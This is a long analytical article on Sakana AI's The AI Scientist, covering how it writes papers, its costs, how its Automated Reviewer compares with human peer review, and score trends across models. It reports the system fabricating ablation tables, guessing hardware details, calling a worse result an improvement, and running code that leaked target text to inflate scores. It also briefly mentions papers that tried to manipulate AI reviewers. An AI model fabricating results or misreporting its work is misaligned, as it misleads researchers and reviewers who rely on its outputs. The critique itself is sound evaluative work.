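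An error that makes results look better is more dangerous than one that stops a method from working, which will often produce poor results and may lead the search to drop the node. In the 2024 experiments with the language template, a few ideas let the network see some of the text it was supposed to predict, which improved its scores without making it better at prediction. A search that favours good measurements would probably select such a node, pass it to the next stage and build the rest of the project on it.

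The language model that compares the nodes could in principle spot a result that is too good to be true. Its prompt in the published code warns against relying too heavily on validation loss, because nodes may have different objectives or training methods, as the blog post points out. If one node changes the formula for the loss, its losses can no longer be compared directly with those of other nodes. The 2024 version sometimes overlooked this when comparing a new method with the baseline. Even with the warning, the model still has to work out which numbers are comparable. The Nature article gives no figures on how often an expert would have chosen the same node.

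A wrong choice matters most between stages, because only one node goes forward. The search can return to earlier nodes within a stage, but the stages follow a fixed order. If the model picks a flawed prototype at the end of stage 1, the system will tune that prototype, then run the main experiments and then the ablations on it.

Searching more nodes gives the system more chances to find a good experiment, and papers from larger searches received higher scores from the Automated Reviewer. But the reviewer reads the finished paper, not the code, so if the code tested something other than the planned idea and the paper still describes the plan, the score will not reflect the mismatch.

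## Writing the paper, and what a finished paper costs

When the experiments end, The AI Scientist has a folder of code, measurements, plots and notes. Some earlier discovery systems stopped at about this point, including FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that found new results in mathematics. The team wrote in the 2024 preprint that it wanted full papers because people can read and learn from them, and reviewers already know how to judge them.

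Both versions write the paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language that mixes text with commands. A program called a compiler turns the file into a PDF, and a single missing bracket can stop it.

### Filling in a blank paper, section by section

In the template-based version, Aider fills in a blank conference paper in a fixed order: introduction, background, methods, experimental setup, results and conclusion. It works from the notes, the plots and the sections it has already written. The prompt includes brief tips for each section, based on a popular guide to writing machine-learning papers. Aider revises each section once as it goes. It leaves out citations at first and writes only a skeleton of the related work section, which it completes after a literature search.

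The draft is often wordy and repetitive, so Aider goes through it again to cut duplicated material. The software then compiles the file and sends any errors back to Aider, for up to five rounds of corrections.

Compiling the paper was a serious obstacle in 2024. Across the three research topics, GPT-4o completed experiments for 69 ideas but produced only 45 papers, which the team blames on the model's trouble with LaTeX. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a paper for all 83 of its successful ideas. A paper that compiled could still be incomplete. DeepSeek Coder and Llama often left out sections or results, and two of the ten papers the team showcased had no related work section.

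### Drafting in one pass, then revising

The template-free version starts by having a language model summarize the baseline, the main experiments and the ablations, and list the files that hold the measurements. In another request, a model writes a single Python script that draws all the final figures from those files, with up to three related plots side by side. The script handles each plot separately, so if one fails, it can still draw the others.

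A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, then writes the whole paper in one pass. It receives the original idea, the summaries, the plotting script and a vision-language model's descriptions of the figures. For the workshop submissions, the team wrote a special prompt with the workshop's theme, its four-page limit and a reminder that negative or inconclusive findings count as valid contributions.

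Several rounds of revision follow. Yamada and colleagues publish the prompt, which brings together:

- warnings from chktex, a program that checks LaTeX files for mistakes
- the paper's current length and the page limit
- figures that the paper doesn't use, and references to figures that don't exist
- figures that seem to appear in both the main text and the appendix
- the vision-language model's comments on each figure

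To produce those comments, the software takes a screenshot of each figure and sends it to GPT-4o with the caption, the paper's abstract and the passages that mention the figure. GPT-4o describes the figure, then assesses it along with the caption and the discussion in the text. It might report that a caption overstates what the plot shows. In a separate round, the writing model can merge sparse figures, move minor ones to the appendix or delete them.

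The template-based version lacked this visual feedback. Its tables sometimes ran off the page, and some of its plots were unreadable. The new checks reduced such problems but did not eliminate them. Lu and colleagues still list duplicated figures among the system's common failures, although the revision prompt includes a check for them.

### Twenty rounds of citation search

Both versions find references through Semantic Scholar, the database they also use to check ideas. The system searches for papers to cite in up to 20 rounds. It writes a short justification for each candidate, which guides the writing model on where and how to use the reference. In the template-based version, the software adds the bibliographic entry to the file, so the model doesn't have to type names, titles and dates from memory. In the template-free version, the drafting prompt restricts the model to references in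 a file that the software supplies.

This should prevent the best-known kind of false citation, a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist. The entry can still be wrong, because the database can contain errors. The workshop paper's reference list includes an author called "Mentor", which looks like a label that once preceded someone's name.

A paper can also cite a real source for the wrong claim. The workshop paper cited a 2016 textbook for the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. The textbook exists and discusses LSTMs, so searching for its title wouldn't reveal the error. A checker has to know who invented the method or trace it back by reading the sources. The written justification for the reference is little help, because the system that chose the reference also wrote it.

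Twenty rounds can still produce a short bibliography. The 2024 paper on the two-branch diffusion model had nine references, and the workshop paper had eight.

### What keeps the text close to the results

Early in the project, the writing prompt called for confidence intervals and ablation studies in every paper. When the system hadn't run the experiments for them, it sometimes invented an entire table of ablation results. The team fixed this by changing the prompt to tell the model to include only results it had directly observed.

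The template-free version has a firmer safeguard for its figures. The plotting script must load the saved measurements or copy single numbers from the summaries, and the prompt forbids made-up data. If the script follows these rules, any curve in the paper comes from a file that an experiment produced. The text has weaker protection. The prompts repeatedly tell the model not to hallucinate, and the model must consider during revision whether it has, but none of the automatic checks in the revision prompt compares the numbers in the text with the saved files.

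The team checked the main results table of the diffusion paper against the logs and found that the model had copied every figure accurately and rounded it correctly to three decimal places. But the model wrote in the same paper that the experiments ran on V100 graphics processors, when they ran on H100s. It had no information about the hardware, so it guessed. It also guessed the version of PyTorch, the software library it was using.

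Correct numbers can come with a wrong interpretation. The diffusion paper reported a "3.3% improvement" on one dataset, but the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093, which is a worse result. Both numbers were correct, so software that only matched numbers to files would have missed the mistake.

The AI Scientist is also weak at reading plots, even with a vision-language model checking the captions. One caption in the workshop paper described two networks as similarly accurate, although the plot showed one far ahead at 100%. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the conclusion in the main text influenced the caption. The design of the check may contribute, because GPT-4o receives the abstract and relevant passages along with the image, and a wrong conclusion in that text could bias its reading of the plot. The check would be more independent if the model described the plot before receiving any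 of the text.

None of the safeguards at this stage can catch certain other errors. A paper with no invented numbers can still report the output of faulty code. It can also leave out essential information. For a 2024 paper on writing styles, the system trained a language model with style labels that seem to have been assigned at random at every step, and the paper didn't explain where the labels came from.

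The preprint advised against taking the papers' scientific content "at face value" and recommended using the papers as hints of ideas for people to follow up.

### The watermark

Sakana AI watermarks all the papers its system generates to show that an AI wrote them, and recommends that other developers do the same. The published copy of the workshop paper also names "AI Scientist-v2" as its author. Such visible labels would have spoiled the workshop experiment, in which reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones.

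Someone who wanted to pass off one of the system's papers as their own could remove the watermark, because the code is public and the system produces an editable LaTeX file. It is unclear whether the licence forbids this. *AI Scientist-v2*, an online guide to the template-free code, describes a custom licence that requires users to disclose the AI's role in anything they publish. Lu and colleagues give the licence for both versions as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such requirement.

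### The claim of 15 dollars a paper

In 2024 the team reported an average cost of less than $15 per paper. They divided the cost of each run, which began with about 50 ideas, by the number of papers it produced, so the figure includes the cost of ideas that failed. The table adds up the preprint's figures for the three topics.

| Model | Ideas that got through experiments | Papers completed | Cost of three runs | Cost per paper |
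|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 83 | about $750 | about $9 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 45 | about $900 | about $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 93 | 90 | about $30 | about $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72 | 72 | about $360 | about $5 |

The claim holds on all three topics for Claude, which the team considered the best writer, but on none of them for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's papers cost almost nothing, but many had parts missing.

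These amounts appear to cover only the fees for using the language models. Each run took about 12 hours on eight H100s, or 96 processor-hours, which no one could rent for the $10 that a DeepSeek run cost. If each processor rented for $2 an hour, for example, the processors would add $192 to a run, or between $5 and $10 for each paper produced with Claude. The team notes that the experiments were small enough to run on cheaper hardware in about the same time.

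The price also excludes human labor, and an hour of a researcher's time could easily cost more than the paper. People had to write the code template for each topic, and they still have to check the results.

### About 140 dollars, and what that leaves out

The template-free version does far more work on each paper and takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to finish one. The 2024 system, using Claude, finished a paper every 20 to 35 minutes on average because it worked through many small projects in one run.

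Jeff Clune estimated the cost of a finished paper at around $140, according to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. The magazine doesn't break the figure down. The online guide to the code puts the ideas at a few dollars, the experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $15 to $20 and the writing with o1 at about $5, for a total of roughly $25 in model fees per run. Processor time, more expensive models or repeated attempts could each account for some of the difference.

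Some runs don't produce a usable paper. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a summary of the public code, reports that the template-free version succeeds less often than the template-based one. If half the runs fail, each finished paper costs twice as much as a single run.

The larger omission is the cost of the work that the team didn't submit. For the workshop, the team chose three of about forty ideas, ran the full system on each several times with different random seeds, and picked the best manuscript for each idea. Yamada and colleagues don't report how many runs this took. The cost of the run that produced the successful paper is therefore only part of what the team spent to get it.

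Lu and colleagues argue that the selection didn't change the papers themselves, and that without it the system would have produced the same three along with many others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that people improved the text, but it also means that human judgement reduced the cost. Running all forty ideas once at $140 each would have cost $5,600, and running several seeds per idea would have multiplied that. Someone would still have had to find the three best papers.

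The selection took skilled work, and neither the $15 nor the $140 figure includes the team's time. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. The AI Scientist's 15 hours are the running time of one successful attempt, whereas the student's semester includes failed experiments, choosing what to submit and much of the checking. The AI Scientist is still very likely faster and cheaper at producing a draft. How much it saves on a trustworthy paper depends on how long the checking takes, and the developers haven't published that figure.

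## The Automated Reviewer and how far it matches human reviewers

Checking a paper by hand can take an expert hours, and The AI Scientist can produce papers faster than anyone could read them. Lu and colleagues therefore built the Automated Reviewer to judge them. They used its scores to compare papers made with different language models and different amounts of computing. They describe it as "performing on par with human reviewers" at predicting which papers a conference will accept.

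### Five reviews and an area chair

The Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that the team chose for its low cost. The model receives a paper's PDF and a prompt that assigns it the role of an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue. The prompt includes NeurIPS's guidelines for human reviewers.

The model fills in a form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and any ethical concerns. It also gives scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a rating of its own confidence and a preliminary decision. The software repeats this until it has five reviews. It then sends all five to the model with instructions to act as an area chair, find the consensus and make the final decision.

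The model writes each of the five reviews without access to the others. But because all five come from one model and one set of guidelines, they probably share the same blind spots, whereas human reviewers bring different training and interests. The 2024 preprint described an earlier reviewer that ran on GPT-4o. The team found that combining five of its reviews did little to improve accuracy, though it can make the verdict more stable. Having the model revise its own review and showing it one example review each raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

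### Two committees for the same paper

The team tested the Automated Reviewer by comparing its decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a second set from 2025.

Human reviewers also disagree about papers, so the test needed a human baseline. Lu and colleagues took theirs from *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). As program chairs of NeurIPS, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues chose 10% of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, which had their own reviewers and area chairs. The committees did not know about the experiment.

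Of the 882 papers, one set of committees accepted 206 and the other accepted 195. The two decisions differed for 203 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed for about 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

The program chairs surveyed area chairs who had handled split decisions, and in 48% of the responses, the area chairs called the paper borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

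The human figures in the Nature article therefore measure how well one committee's decision predicts another's, not how often a single reviewer is right or how well people recognize good research. The Automated Reviewer had to predict decisions of the same kind, many of which a second committee would have reversed. Even a perfect judge of quality would score well below 100% on such a test, so a modest score partly reflects noise in the decisions.

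The human baseline may also be a little too low. Some authors replied in detail only to the committee that had scored their paper higher, which would have pushed the two committees' decisions further apart.

### Four measures of agreement

In these measures, a "positive" is a recommendation to accept.

- The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept.
- The false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would reject.
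- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: accepted papers that the reviewer accepts, and rejected papers that it rejects. Tossing a coin gives about 0.50, and so does rejecting everything.
- The F1 score is 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts, FP the number of rejected papers it accepts, and FN the number of accepted papers it rejects. A perfect score is 1. Correct rejections do not appear in the formula.

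| Measure | Human committees (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The Automated Reviewer does about as well as the human committees on balanced accuracy. The team found no statistically significant difference for either set of papers, but with samples of this size the true figures could still differ by roughly five percentage points in either direction.

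Lu and colleagues write that the reviewer can replicate "the collective judgement of human reviewers with high fidelity". "High fidelity" is a generous description of a balanced accuracy of 0.66, which is about a third of the way from chance (0.5) to perfect agreement (1.0). The human committees scored no higher, and the phrase would be generous for their result too.

The Automated Reviewer compares less well with humans on plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match. The human committees scored 73%, while the Automated Reviewer scored 65% on the older papers and 63% on the newer ones. A program that rejected every paper would also have scored 65% on the older set. Balanced accuracy is the better measure here because rejecting everything scores no better than chance on it.

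### One hundred papers from 2025

ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 test set. This is higher than the conference's overall rate of 32%, perhaps because the test set left out withdrawn papers.

The Automated Reviewer accepts about 37 of the 44 papers that ICLR accepted and rejects the other 7. It also accepts about 29 of the 56 that ICLR rejected. In total, it accepts about 66 papers, 50% more than ICLR did. Its F1 score is 2 × 37 / (2 × 37 + 29 + 7), or about 0.67, as in the table.

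A program that accepted all 100 papers without reading them would have an F1 score of 2 × 44 / (2 × 44 + 56), or about 0.61, well above the human committees' 0.49. A lenient reviewer can get a high F1 score when a large share of the papers are acceptances.

The share of accepted papers was much lower in the NeurIPS experiment, at about 27% if one leaves out 118 papers that authors withdrew after the first reviews. Leaving out those papers also makes the human figures match the published counts. In the ICLR example, a human committee with the same error rates would accept about 21 of the 44 good papers and 9 or 10 of the other 56, giving an F1 score of about 0.57.

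The calculation also works in the other direction, by applying the Automated Reviewer's error rates to the NeurIPS mix:

| Who decides | F1 if 44% of papers are acceptances | F1 if 27% are acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer (2025 error rates) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Human committee | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| A program that accepts everything | 0.61 | 0.42 |

The Nature article compares the 0.67 in the first column with the 0.49 in the second, a gap of 0.18. With the same mix of papers for both, the gap shrinks to 0.10 or 0.02. The team reports that the Automated Reviewer's advantage on F1 is statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't correct for the different mix.

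Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact because ICLR and NeurIPS received different papers. They had few alternatives, since ICLR is the only main machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions, and the 2021 NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one of its kind. The mismatch weakens the claim of a higher F1 score much more than the claim of parity in balanced accuracy, because F1 depends directly on the share of accepted papers and balanced accuracy does not.

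### Papers the model may have seen before

The model's training data may include some of ICLR's public reviews and decisions. The model could then reproduce the decision on a paper instead of evaluating it, a problem known as data contamination. The team included papers from 2025 because those decisions came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

Balanced accuracy was three percentage points lower on the 2025 papers. Lu and colleagues conclude that contamination may exist but had "at most, a minimal effect". The drop came entirely from rejected papers, of which the reviewer wrongly accepted 52%, up from 45%. It wrongly rejected 17% of accepted papers in both periods. Contamination could explain the increase, but so could ordinary differences between papers from different years, or chance, given the wide margins of error.

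The check is good, and it makes 66% the safer estimate of how well the reviewer would do on a new paper. Sakana AI gives the 69% figure in its announcement and adds that the match with human judgement also holds for papers from after the cutoff.

### Similar averages, opposite errors

Human committees and the Automated Reviewer have similar balanced accuracy but make opposite mistakes. A human committee rejects about half of the papers that another committee would accept, but accepts only 17% of those the other would reject. The Automated Reviewer accepts most of the good papers but also about half of the papers that were rejected.

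False positives are a bigger problem than false negatives when a system can generate papers in bulk. Suppose The AI Scientist writes 100 papers and 10 of them deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would approve about 8 of those 10 and about 47 of the other 90, so only about one in seven approved papers would deserve acceptance. A human committee would approve only about 5 of the 10 good papers, but it would also approve only about 15 of the others, so about one in four approved papers would deserve acceptance.

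A developer can change the balance between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting papers by moving the score a paper needs for acceptance. The 2024 preprint tested several models on 500 ICLR papers from 2022, and the models' own recommendations were often extreme. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of those ICLR had accepted. The team got more reasonable results by ignoring these recommendations and setting a minimum score for acceptance, which was 6 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude because Claude was persistently too optimistic.

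With an acceptance threshold of 6, the GPT-4o reviewer had a false positive rate of 0.31, a false negative rate of 0.39 and a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The newer reviewer's balanced accuracy on the 2025 papers was almost the same. The two tests used different papers, but the comparison suggests that the newer reviewer is mainly more lenient and at most slightly better at telling good papers from bad.

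A higher acceptance threshold would presumably reduce the newer reviewer's false positives but also make it reject more good papers. It is hard to say how good that trade would be. The article reports AUC, which can summarize performance across all thresholds, but the values are almost identical to the balanced accuracies. They would be if AUC were calculated from the final yes-or-no decisions, in which case it adds no information about other thresholds.

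### When the paper is machine-written

The error rates come from ICLR submissions, which people wrote, though increasingly with help from language models. The team then used the Automated Reviewer on papers written by The AI Scientist, where the signs of quality may be different.

A language model can produce clear prose, tidy tables and a thorough-looking set of ablations for an experiment that never tested the idea. These are some evidence of competence when a person produces them, because they take skill and effort. The Automated Reviewer reads only the PDF, so it has little else to judge by. The earlier reviewer recommended rejecting the 2024 paper on two-branch diffusion models, with a score of 5, but for reasons such as simple datasets, heavy computing requirements and a lack of theory, not because of the faulty code.

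Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every submission to have an AI system as its main author and tested AI reviewers on these papers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that they first tested their reviewing prompt on ICLR papers and revised it to bring the AI scores closer to human ones. They then used the same prompt with three models to score 253 submissions from 1 to 6.

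Some models scored much more strictly than others. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.23. Human experts then scored the 79 papers with the highest average AI scores. GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average and Claude's by 1.09, but Gemini's differed by 2.73, more than half the length of the scale. One Gemini review described a paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or picked out the favorable results.

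So tuning a reviewer on ICLR papers doesn't guarantee that its scores will make sense for machine-written ones. Two of the three AI reviewers still came fairly close to the experts. Bianchi and colleagues had also tuned the prompt for correlation, which can be high even if one reviewer is consistently more generous than another.

Language models might also favor writing that resembles their own. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers scored machine-written papers above human-written ones. People then judged the 15 pairs of papers on the same subject with the largest gaps in AI scores, and preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Because these pairs were the most extreme, they are weak evidence of how large the bias usually is.

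*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), by contrast, found that AI reviews did not especially favor papers written with the help of language models. The study covered 60 such ICLR papers and 480 written without that help, and the AI reviews were more generous than the human ones to both groups. People still wrote the AI-assisted papers, so the finding may not extend to papers produced entirely by an AI system.

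If the Automated Reviewer overrates all machine-written papers by the same amount, it can still rank them correctly, even though its scores are too high to compare with a conference's acceptance threshold. But if it gives higher scores for polished writing, a better writing model could raise the score without improving the research.

The risk would grow if the team used the option to add review scores to the archive of ideas, because any errors in those scores would then influence what the system studied next.

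### What AI reviewers could do by late 2026

The models of 2026 write much better reviews than earlier models did. In October, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a draft before its author submits it to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

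OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without being told which were AI-written, and rated the AI review better overall in every pair. Three former journal editors also compared ten of the pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did.

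Using an AI judge is an obvious weakness, because one language model may prefer another's style. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the style of the AI ones, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. GPT-5.5 also made its overall choices without access to the paper under review. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it was later given the full manuscript.

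Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, is not convinced, objecting that AI models think alike and that the editors could not judge the scientific depth of a review without reading the paper as closely as a reviewer does. He also points to a survey from AAAI-26, a conference that added an AI review to the human ones for about 23,000 papers. Authors there rated the AI reviews higher in more categories than the human ones, but named weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and wordiness as the AI reviews' main faults.

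King and Worthington's study provides little evidence about how well the Automated Reviewer does its main job. rapidPeer reviewers are instructed to help the author, and not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. A reviewer who is excellent at finding things to improve may still be poor at deciding what to accept. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers.

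Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, think researchers should focus less on reviewers' verdicts. They cite the Nature article as one of several studies that compare only overall scores or decisions. Two reviewers can both recommend rejection even if one has found a fatal error and the other has misread the paper. So the team had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals.

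The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers were limited to five points per paper, while the human reviews averaged about nine, so leaving out minor complaints may have helped the AI reviewers' scores. Two AI reviewers raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Those AI reviewers were models from different companies, while the Automated Reviewer's five reviews all come from one company.

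### Verdicts that depend on the model and the prompt

Evidence on accept-or-reject decisions is less encouraging. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested three newer models on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than guessing but was far from reliable. Its AUC was 0.71, which means it would score a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time.

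Claude's scores were also closer to the average human score than a single human reviewer's were, while those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were further away. This measure can favor a reviewer that gives every paper a middling score, which would keep the errors small without separating good papers from bad.

Many models still score papers too high. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave a set of ICLR 2026 papers an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and models from the Llama and Qwen families gave about 7.9. The wording of the prompt can affect the review as much as the paper does. *Gen-Review* (2025) found that a neutral prompt produced mostly favorable reviews, a negative prompt always produced a rejection, and a positive prompt almost always produced a score of 8 or 9.

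Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found the opposite tendency with four current models and 200 articles that leading journals had already published. Three quarters of the AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection. The rate was 17.5% for one model and 100% for another, so a paper's outcome could depend largely on which model reviewed it. Asking for major revisions isn't always a mistake, even with a good paper. Hamroun also planted one serious flaw in each article, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

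AI reviewers can also be deliberately manipulated, as *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reported in Science News. At Agents4Science, the organizers' software detected two papers that tried to influence the AI reviewers, and neither was accepted. The Automated Reviewer's error rates come mostly from papers whose authors had no reason to expect an AI reviewer, and the rates could be considerably higher for papers written with one in mind.

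Newer conference data will not give as clean a human baseline either. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann et al., 2026) reports that detection software classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as AI-generated. An automated reviewer's agreement with that year's decisions may therefore partly reflect agreement with other language models.

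## Do better models and more computing produce better papers?

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score papers in bulk, which let them compare many set-ups of The AI Scientist. They tested language models released over about two years and, separately, varied the number of experiments the system ran. Average scores rose with newer models and with more experiments. The team concludes that future versions will be "substantially more capable".

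### Scores by release date

The first comparison covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each point on the chart is the average score of papers on three ideas, with three papers from the template-based version or six from the template-free version. With so few papers, one failed project can shift a point noticeably.

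The chart's vertical axis stops at 6, but the reviewer uses the NeurIPS scale, which goes up to 10. A 4 means "borderline reject" and a 5 means "borderline accept". Workshops are less strict, so Lu and colleagues treat a conference score of 4 as roughly borderline for a workshop. They write that papers from recent models "approach borderline acceptability" for workshops, which suggests an average a little below 4.

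The supplement to the article gives exact averages for the larger template-based runs with models from 2024:

| Model | Diffusion models | Language models | Grokking | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.97 | 2.89 | 3.40 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 2.61 | 2.63 | 2.81 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 2 |

The best model of 2024 therefore averaged about 3. If the models of mid-2025 averaged just under 4, the gain over a year was about one point at most, and some of it may have come from the new version of the system.

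### How much the release date explains

The line that the team fitted to the scores has an R² of 0.517. R² measures how much better the line predicts the scores than their overall average does:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A value of 0 means the line predicts scores no better than their average does, and 1 means every score is exactly on the line. The value of 0.517 means the release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A prediction from the line would typically be off by about 70% as much as a guess that ignored the date.

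The article also reports a P value below 0.00001. If scores and dates were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. That figure probably overstates the certainty. The chart labels 13 points, and 13 averages with an R² of 0.517 would give a P value of about 0.006. The team seems to have counted individual papers or reviews as separate evidence, but papers by the same model share a release date, so they aren't separate tests of whether newer models do better. Even at 0.006, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

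It is harder to tell what caused the rise. The Vector Institute calls the release date "a good proxy" for a model's capability, but many things changed over those two years. Newer models write better code and prose. Some, such as o1 and o3, were trained to reason at length before answering. The team let Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 20,000 tokens at a time when coding, compared with 8,192 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later models were also trained on more recent research, possibly including The AI Scientist's own published code and papers. The team also fitted a single line to both versions of the system, so the result depends partly on which models ran on which version.

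A later release date does not by itself mean better papers. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a month after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama's papers scored less than half as high. The date chart leaves out Llama and shows only successive models from three leading companies. A wider selection might have fitted the trend line less well.

### Scores by number of experiments

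In the second comparison, the team changed only the number of nodes (experiments in the search tree), and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code throughout. The team tested totals of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes, split equally between the main experiments and the ablations. These totals exclude the earlier stages, which build and tune the first prototype.

The team saved the search from the main stage and reused it for the smaller budgets. For the 8-node budget, for example, the system considered only the first four nodes of the saved search, picked the best and ran four ablation nodes from there. Because all the budgets share the same early experiments, a lucky start cannot favor one of them.

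Each point on the chart is marked "n = 30", which according to the supplement means 30 reviews of only six papers, two for each of three ideas. Reviewing the same paper five times shows how consistent the reviewer is but adds little information about how good the system's papers are in general. The team calculated its error bars as if it had 30 separate results. If the five reviews of each paper had agreed perfectly, the correct error bars would be about 2.2 times as long.

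The effect is also modest. The chart's vertical axis runs only from 3.2 to 4.0, so eight times as many nodes raised the average score by less than 0.8 points, or less than 0.27 points per doubling. Even the largest search did not bring the average above "borderline reject". Lu and colleagues call the correlation between computing and quality strong, but they give no coefficient in the article.

### Is it a scaling law?

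Sakana AI announced the result for newer models as "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, this term usually refers to a formula that relates a model's loss to the amount of computing, the amount of data or the number of adjustable values used in training. A common form is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and E is a value the loss never goes below. Researchers estimate E, a and b from small training runs, then use the formula to predict how well a much larger model will do before they train it. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing would remove about 11% of the loss above E.

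The release-date trend does not meet this standard. A release date is not a resource that developers can increase, and the article has no formula that predicts a paper's score from the model's size or training compute. The trend also leaves about half of the variation in scores unexplained.

The node result is closer to a scaling law because a user can choose to pay for more nodes. But the team tested only four budgets, with six papers each, and did not publish a formula for predicting the score at 64 or 320 nodes. The Nature article does not call either result a scaling law, and "trend" would be more accurate.

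The Vector Institute goes further than the article, calling the current system "a floor, not a ceiling". Better models will probably improve the system, but the chart cannot show how long the scores will keep rising or where they will level off.

### Better research or better-looking papers?

A language model gave all of these scores, so they may partly reflect better writing. The Automated Reviewer receives only the text extracted from the PDF, without the figures, and does not search the literature.

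The reviewer may also favor papers by models similar to the one it runs on. It uses o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o3, one of the models on the chart.

Writing style is less of a problem in the node comparison, where the same models produced all the papers. But a larger search gives the system more results and ablations to report, which can make the paper look more thorough.

Lu and colleagues can reasonably reply that the automated reviewer agreed with ICLR's decisions about as well as one human committee agrees with another. A reviewer that responded only to style would probably not do that well, unless good style and good research usually go together in papers written by people.

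Better models and more computing may well go together with better papers. *PaperScorer* (2026) trained a fairly small language model, with about 7 billion adjustable values, on past ICLR decisions. The model correctly classified 63% of accepted papers and 69% of rejected ones. Its balanced accuracy of 66% equals the Automated Reviewer's on papers from 2025, though the two tests used different papers. Still, a small model seems able to reach this level by learning what accepted papers tend to look like, without checking whether their results are right.

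The AI Scientist's papers also fall in a different range of quality from the papers used in the validation. Most of their average scores are well below the borderline for a top conference, and the validation did not test whether a paper with a 3 is better than one with a 2. It also did not test whether the reviewer applies the same standard to papers by GPT-4 and papers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it scores newer models' papers more leniently, the scores would rise even if the research stayed the same.

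The three workshop submissions provide one small check of the Automated Reviewer on machine-written papers. With its usual prompt, it placed all three below the bar for a conference. After the team adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standards, it placed one paper above the bar, the same one that the human reviewers had scored above theirs.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random choice among three papers would be right a third of the time. The team may also have known the answer when it adjusted the prompt, since the workshop had promised its decisions by 5 March 2025 and OpenAI did not release o4-mini until April.

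### How fast the length of tasks is growing

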